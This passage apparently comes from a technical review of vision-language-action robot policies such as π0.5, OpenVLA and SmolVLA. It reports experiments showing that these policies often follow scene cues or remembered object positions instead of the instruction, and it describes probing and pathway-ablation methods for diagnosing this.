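| Policy | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
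|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 3% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

The first three policies mostly followed the scene, and the last three mostly followed the instruction. None of them reliably reached for the requested object. The last three would have passed a swap test that recorded only whether behaviour changed with the instruction.

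By contrast, when Jiang and colleagues asked π0.5 for another object in an Object scene, it went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in 13.0%. The two teams may have used different trained versions of the policy, and the choice of objects may also explain part of the difference in results. The Object tasks place their targets at one of only two positions, so the original target sometimes stands where the requested object was in training. Both shortcuts then lead to the same object, and a researcher who records only which object the robot grasps can't tell them apart.

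The problem also occurs on physical robots. Jiang and colleagues found that in six real scenes, π0.5 picked up the requested object in 5.8% of trials and the original target in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

Chen and colleagues classified what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes. It repeated the original task's behaviour in 52% and performed another task from training in 15%. It at least roughly followed the change in 27%, and its movements were incoherent in 4%. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went to the object now in the target's usual place, so the policy was using vision to guide its movements but not to choose the right object.

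They also trained policies on demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. On a physical robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. Making one cue insufficient helps only if the policy can find the right action from the other cues. In an early version that failed, mirroring the simulated scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

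### A visual tag that the policy never learned

Xie and Alanwar tried to create a scene shortcut by painting coloured squares on training images. They fine-tuned two copies of OpenVLA, one with squares and one without, on 428 demonstrations of LIBERO's Goal tasks, where normally only the instruction identifies the task. The square had a different colour for each of the ten tasks. It was 32 pixels wide, near the corner of the main camera's 256-pixel-wide image, and its colour remained visible after the random cropping used in training. Each copy trained for 15,005 steps, updating only a small set of added weights.

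The policy didn't learn to use the square, even though the square identified the task in every training image, which made $H(\ell \mid v)$ zero and the instruction unnecessary. When the square indicated one task and the instruction named another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the control. With an unreadable instruction, it completed the square's task about as rarely as the control did. Removing the square, or changing its colour to match the instruction, changed no result by more than 5 points, which is about the margin of error.

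Xie and Alanwar suggest that because the original model could already process language, the policy could use the instruction to fit the demonstrations before it had learned what the colours meant. This reverses the usual pattern of gradient starvation, in which learning from the task label leaves little gradient for learning from the content. They didn't vary the language head start, though, and the square's small size (1/64 of the image) or the limited fine-tuning may also have mattered. They also trained only one copy of the model with squares.

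Other policies do learn visual cues that accompany an instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, the researchers trained policies on two tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instructed one in 99% of the swapped trials, and π0.5 did so in all of them. SmolVLA never did, although it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. A version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 45% of trials.

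The π models had also learned to process language before this training, so earlier language training doesn't always protect a policy from the shortcut. The strength of the visual cue may matter more, since a change of viewpoint affects the whole image. Tests on a physical robot support this explanation. When only the colour of a cup matched the task, SmolVLA took the shortcut in none of the trials and the version with the older model did so in 17.5%. When a blue towel in the background also distinguished the tasks, these figures rose to 27.5% and 100%. The researchers trained only one copy for each of these conditions.

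### Looking inside a policy

A policy has no list of chosen experts to inspect, but researchers can look for the instruction in its internal vectors. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors for the instruction's words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The classifiers identified the requested object almost perfectly, although the policies usually went for another one. The classifiers read the vectors of the words that named the object, so their accuracy shows only that the name wasn't completely lost. It doesn't show that the policy had found the object in the image.

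Later training can also make a policy ignore information that remains available. *When Listening Becomes Easier* trained a classifier to recognise the task from the image features, and trained the image pathway to make that classifier fail. π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to zero, and its success rate when the cues conflicted rose from 0% to 48%. New classifiers could still recover the task from the images afterwards.

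Zhang and colleagues came closer to observing a route. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the part of the model that generates movements directly, or the object's name can reach it through the image tokens. The researchers blocked each pathway separately in 200 trials with moved objects, and their count excluded cases in which a shortcut could have led to the right object.

| Pathway blocked | Reached the moved object |
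|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

π0.5 can use the object's name to find it in the image, but the direct pathway often sends the arm to the object's old place. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded when the direct pathway was blocked, because both pathways led to the same place. Someone who tested only those scenes would have concluded that the direct pathway hardly mattered.

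In a swap test of the direct pathway, the image tokens read the correct instruction while the movement generator read the instruction for another object. In 50 trials with a moved carton of orange juice, the gripper went to that other object's usual place 16 times, compared with none when both parts read the correct instruction. Changing the instruction in this pathway alone could therefore redirect the arm to a remembered place.

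The finding also suggested a remedy that required no further training. Strengthening the image pathway's effect and removing the direct pathway's effect raised π0.5's success rate on the Object tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

### Which parts of the router test carry over

Without a router, the experimenter can still estimate how well each cue identifies the task, try several replacements for the suspect cue, swap cues, and retrain without one of them. For a robot, the experimenter should estimate $H(\ell \mid v)$ separately for the first frames, because an average over the whole demonstration hides how ambiguous they are. In a swap test, the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut must also predict different movements.

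Per-input agreement and the mutual information between task and expert do require an observable choice. For some robot tasks, the place where the gripper first closes can serve as one, which helps separate a wrong choice from poor execution. In one test by Zhang and colleagues with moved objects, SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right object in 88.8% of trials but completed none of the tasks. Judged by its success rate alone, it would have seemed unable to identify the object. But the gripper's position shows which behaviour the policy chose, not which part of the model made the choice, because different internal pathways can lead to the same position.

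Restoring the old routes, which shows how much of the lost accuracy was due to routing, is the hardest step to transfer to a model without a router. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by replacing π0.5's internal state with one recorded from another task. The arm ended nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none when the state was not replaced, but it never completed the task. The recorded state contained an old image as well as the instruction, so the policy was no longer acting on the current image. In an MoE model, an experimenter can change which expert processes an input without changing the input.
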